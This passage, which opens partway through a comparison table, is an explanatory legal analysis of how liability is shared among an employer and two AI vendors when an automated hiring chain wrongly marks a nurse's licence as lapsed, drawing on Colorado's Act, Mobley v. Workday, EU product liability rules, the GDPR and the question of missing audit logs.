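|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Vendor A is insolvent | $30,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| The employer is insolvent | Nothing | $21,000 | $30,000 |

Holding the employer liable is simplest for the nurse, who may know only the employer's name. The employer also chose both vendors, connected their tools and decided that nobody would read the summary. Unlike the nurse, it can demand records and compensation from the vendors in its contracts. However, if Vendor A is insolvent, the employer recovers only $3,000 from Vendor B and must cover the other $27,000, three times its share. A small clinic might also have accepted terms that limit what Vendor A has to pay. And Vendor A could sell the same faulty tool to hundreds of employers without being liable to any applicant.

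Dividing liability by fault is fairer to Vendor B, which never had the recording, and gives each company a reason to fix its own step. But the nurse, who had no say in choosing Vendor A, then bears the risk that it cannot pay. This approach also requires the most evidence, because someone has to estimate every share. When a file contains two errors, even a complete set of replays may not produce shares that add up to 100%.

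Joint liability protects the nurse best, since at least one company will probably be able to pay. Companies can check each other's finances and buy insurance more easily than an applicant can. The main objection is that Vendor B might have to pay $30,000 for a mistake that was mostly someone else's. Vendors that fear this might refuse to sell to small employers.

None of the three approaches fully solves the problem of a missing log. If Vendor A has deleted the recording, nobody can tell whether its tool made the mistake or the nurse misspoke. If the employer is liable for the whole chain, the nurse does not have to show which system failed, but still has to show that one of them did. If each company pays according to fault, the court has no sound basis for setting Vendor A's share. Joint liability helps only after the nurse has proved that a particular company is liable.

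The nurse would be best off if the employer were liable for the whole chain, and any vendor proven to be at fault were jointly liable with it.

### Colorado's division of fault

The Act that the Colorado General Assembly passed in 2026 requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed to the violation, but only in discrimination claims. The Act creates no joint liability beyond what existing law permits, and Colorado's general rule in injury cases already limits most defendants to their own share of the damages. If courts treat discrimination claims the same way, the nurse would bear the loss when Vendor A cannot pay its share.

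The Act creates no new right to sue, so the nurse would need a claim under existing law, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, but one wrong word is not discrimination in itself. The Act leaves other rights in place, including those under product liability law. It also preserves the court rules for adding parties to a lawsuit, which would help a nurse who sued the employer before learning of Vendor A.

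A developer is liable only if its system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to by contract. Vendor A would probably owe nothing under these provisions if it had sold its tool only as a note-taking aid, but it could lose this defence if it had advertised faster hiring decisions. The employer would still be liable for choosing to use the notes for scoring.

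The Act also restricts indemnity clauses, in which one company promises to cover another's liability. Such a clause is void if it protects a developer or deployer from damages for its own discriminatory acts. Vendor A therefore could not use its standard terms to make a clinic pay for bias in Vendor A's tool. The Act makes an exception for a developer that supplied the required documents and whose customer used the system in an unintended way. Companies may still insure themselves.

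Employers cannot avoid liability by blaming the software. A similar rule has been in force in Connecticut since 1 October 2026, and Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, describes it as the strictest on employer liability in any US state. Colorado's rule is nearly as strict. Under its Act, using an automated system is no defence to liability under state or federal law.

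### Mobley v. Workday

Federal employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, so a software vendor can argue that the law does not apply to it. *Mobley v. Workday* is testing that argument. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

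Mobley's main theory is that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California allowed this theory to proceed. She held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have handed it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. At that stage she had to assume that his factual allegations were true.

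Lin asked Workday's lawyers about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers without telling them. The lawyers accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. Lin concluded that, without the agent theory, apparently nobody would be liable. Her example shows a serious weakness in holding only the employer liable, at least for claims that depend on intent.

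The agent theory is weakest on control. An agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but employers cannot see how Workday's models reach their results. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that the right to control is enough, and that employers keep it because they can switch features off, override results or end the contract. That argument alone would make too many suppliers agents, since customers can end contracts with almost any supplier.

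Chang limits the theory by asking how much weight the vendor's output carries in the decision. A vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, but not if it only supplies a database without ranking anyone. Lin drew a similar line, saying that a company that makes spreadsheet software would not be an employer's agent if the employer used the software to filter out applicants over forty.

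Vendor B is probably an agent on this test because its score led directly to the rejection, even though the employer set the cut-off. Vendor A is a harder case because its tool did not rate anyone. California's 2025 employment regulations may cover Vendor A, since they apply to anyone who acts for an employer "directly or indirectly" in a function the employer traditionally performs. Writing up an interview for a hiring decision is arguably such a function.

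In 2024 Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact, which do not depend on intent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim for age discrimination, which applicants could choose to join. According to HR Dive, she held in March 2026 that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age.

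In June, a federal judge in California allowed claims against Workday under California law to continue, because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Mills notes that the ruling could extend California law to jobs in other states.

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. Mills reports that the Justice Department argued in a June 2026 memo that federal guidelines on these claims conflict with the main employment discrimination statute. In September, 14 state attorneys general replied that such claims remain valid. The memo doesn't bind Lin, and Mobley's lawsuit doesn't depend on federal enforcement.

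On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin not to let applicants sue as a class and to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone or whether Workday was the employers' agent.

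### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the maker of a defective product is liable for certain harms even if nobody proves that it was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt this stricter rule, which applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Some countries will probably be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

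The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its preamble includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, but excludes information. The better view is that Vendor A's tool is the product and its faulty summary is evidence of a defect, although Vendor A might argue that the summary is only information.

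The Directive could help a patient harmed by a chain of AI systems. For example, one tool might omit a penicillin allergy when summarising a patient's record, and a second might then recommend penicillin, causing a severe reaction. The patient would have to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The Directive makes this easier to prove in four ways.

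- If the patient presents a plausible claim, the maker must disclose relevant evidence that it has. The court limits this to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
- If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
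- If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both. The patient must first show that whatever the court is to presume is likely.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. If both makers are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and neither can exclude this liability by contract.

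The nurse would probably get none of this help. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to the preamble, purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves. Wages lost after a rejection are purely economic loss. The nurse could argue that the word "lapsed" corrupted their data, but the employer used that data professionally. The Directive would cover diagnosed depression, but it would still be difficult to show that a summarising tool was unsafe and caused the illness.

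The GDPR offers the nurse a better route. Article 82 allows people to claim compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of the regulation, such as a failure to keep personal data accurate. If several companies are responsible for the same harm, each is liable for all of it and can recover the others' shares. A company that only processes data for the employer is liable only if it breaks its own duties as a processor or disregards the employer's lawful instructions. So in practice, the nurse would claim mainly against the employer. The nurse would have to prove that a breach occurred and caused the nurse harm, but the employer would then have to prove that it was not responsible.

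### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring claims under national law that a company was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose or preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases they would have presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a case where the directive would help.

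The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. The AI Act does not help the nurse, because it regulates companies but gives people no right to compensation.

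New rules might not help the nurse either. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, links the renewed interest in such rules to incidents in which AI companies' experiments caused harm. A law written for such incidents might not cover a false sentence in a job application.

### How missing records decide cases

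In a civil case, the person who makes a claim normally has to prove it. US courts usually require them to show that it is more likely true than not. Missing evidence therefore counts against the affected person, even if only the companies could have kept it.

Suppose investigators know that the word "lapsed" entered the nurse's file at one of three companies. From the surviving logs, they estimate a 45% chance that Vendor A's tool introduced it, a 30% chance that the employer's software did, and a 25% chance that Vendor B's did. One of the companies caused the error, but none of them is more likely than not to have done so. The nurse would lose a separate claim against each company, but would win if the employer were liable for errors anywhere in the chain.

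Courts have sometimes shifted the burden to the defendants in such cases. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had caused it. The California Supreme Court required the medical staff who had been in charge of him to explain what they had done. The nurse's position is similar, but a court might hesitate to apply the rule to companies that barely knew of each other.

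Missing evidence is also central to *Mobley*. To belong to the group bringing the age claims, a person must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not.

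A feature that an employer never used cannot have harmed its applicants, so Workday has a point, but applicants cannot see which features an employer has switched on. Chang reports that in July 2025, when the court was deciding whom to notify, Workday could exclude a customer only by showing that the customer had not received or used AI scores. Workday now wants the lack of evidence to count against the applicants. Bot Mutiny points out that these are Workday's arguments and that the filings do not settle who was scored.

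### Presuming fault when a log is missing

One proposed solution is to presume that a company is at fault if it failed to keep its part of the audit trail, since it can usually store the record cheaply and the affected person has no way to do so. Without such a rule, a company may be less likely to be held liable if it deletes evidence early.

Existing rules cover this only partly. The Product Liability Directive penalises a failure to disclose evidence, but only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a vendor that has already deleted a recording has nothing to disclose. In US federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the company that lost it, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Vendor A's routine deletion after 30 days, before the nurse had complained, would not meet that condition.

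The case against the presumption is that a missing log does not prove a mistake. In 100 disputes where the vendor has deleted the recording, the tool might have misreported the applicant in 40, and the applicant might have misspoken in the other 60. If applicants must prove what happened and have no other evidence, the 40 with good claims lose. If courts presume that the vendor is at fault, all 100 win, including the 60 whose claims are wrong. With the recordings, courts could decide every case correctly. The presumption is therefore useful mainly if it leads vendors to keep records, though a very broad version would also encourage them to store far more personal data than they need.

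A narrower rule would be fairer. It would apply only if the law or a contract required the company to keep the record and the record would have helped settle the point in dispute. The nurse would first have to produce some evidence, such as a valid licence and the summary in which it is marked "lapsed". The court would then presume only that the company's system had introduced the error. The company could rebut this, perhaps with another copy of the recording. The nurse would still have to prove that the error changed the outcome, for example by replay.

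Under this rule, Vendor A would not be presumed at fault if its contract allowed it to delete the recording after 30 days. Colorado's Act requires developers and deployers to keep compliance records for three years, but its examples are items such as version numbers and change logs, not interviews. The employer, however, accepted the 30-day limit and could have saved its own copy. The law could reasonably require employers to keep the source material behind a decision, and apply the presumption to them if they do not. If Vendor A had promised to keep the recording longer and had broken that promise, the employer could compensate the nurse and then use the same presumption to recover the money from Vendor A.
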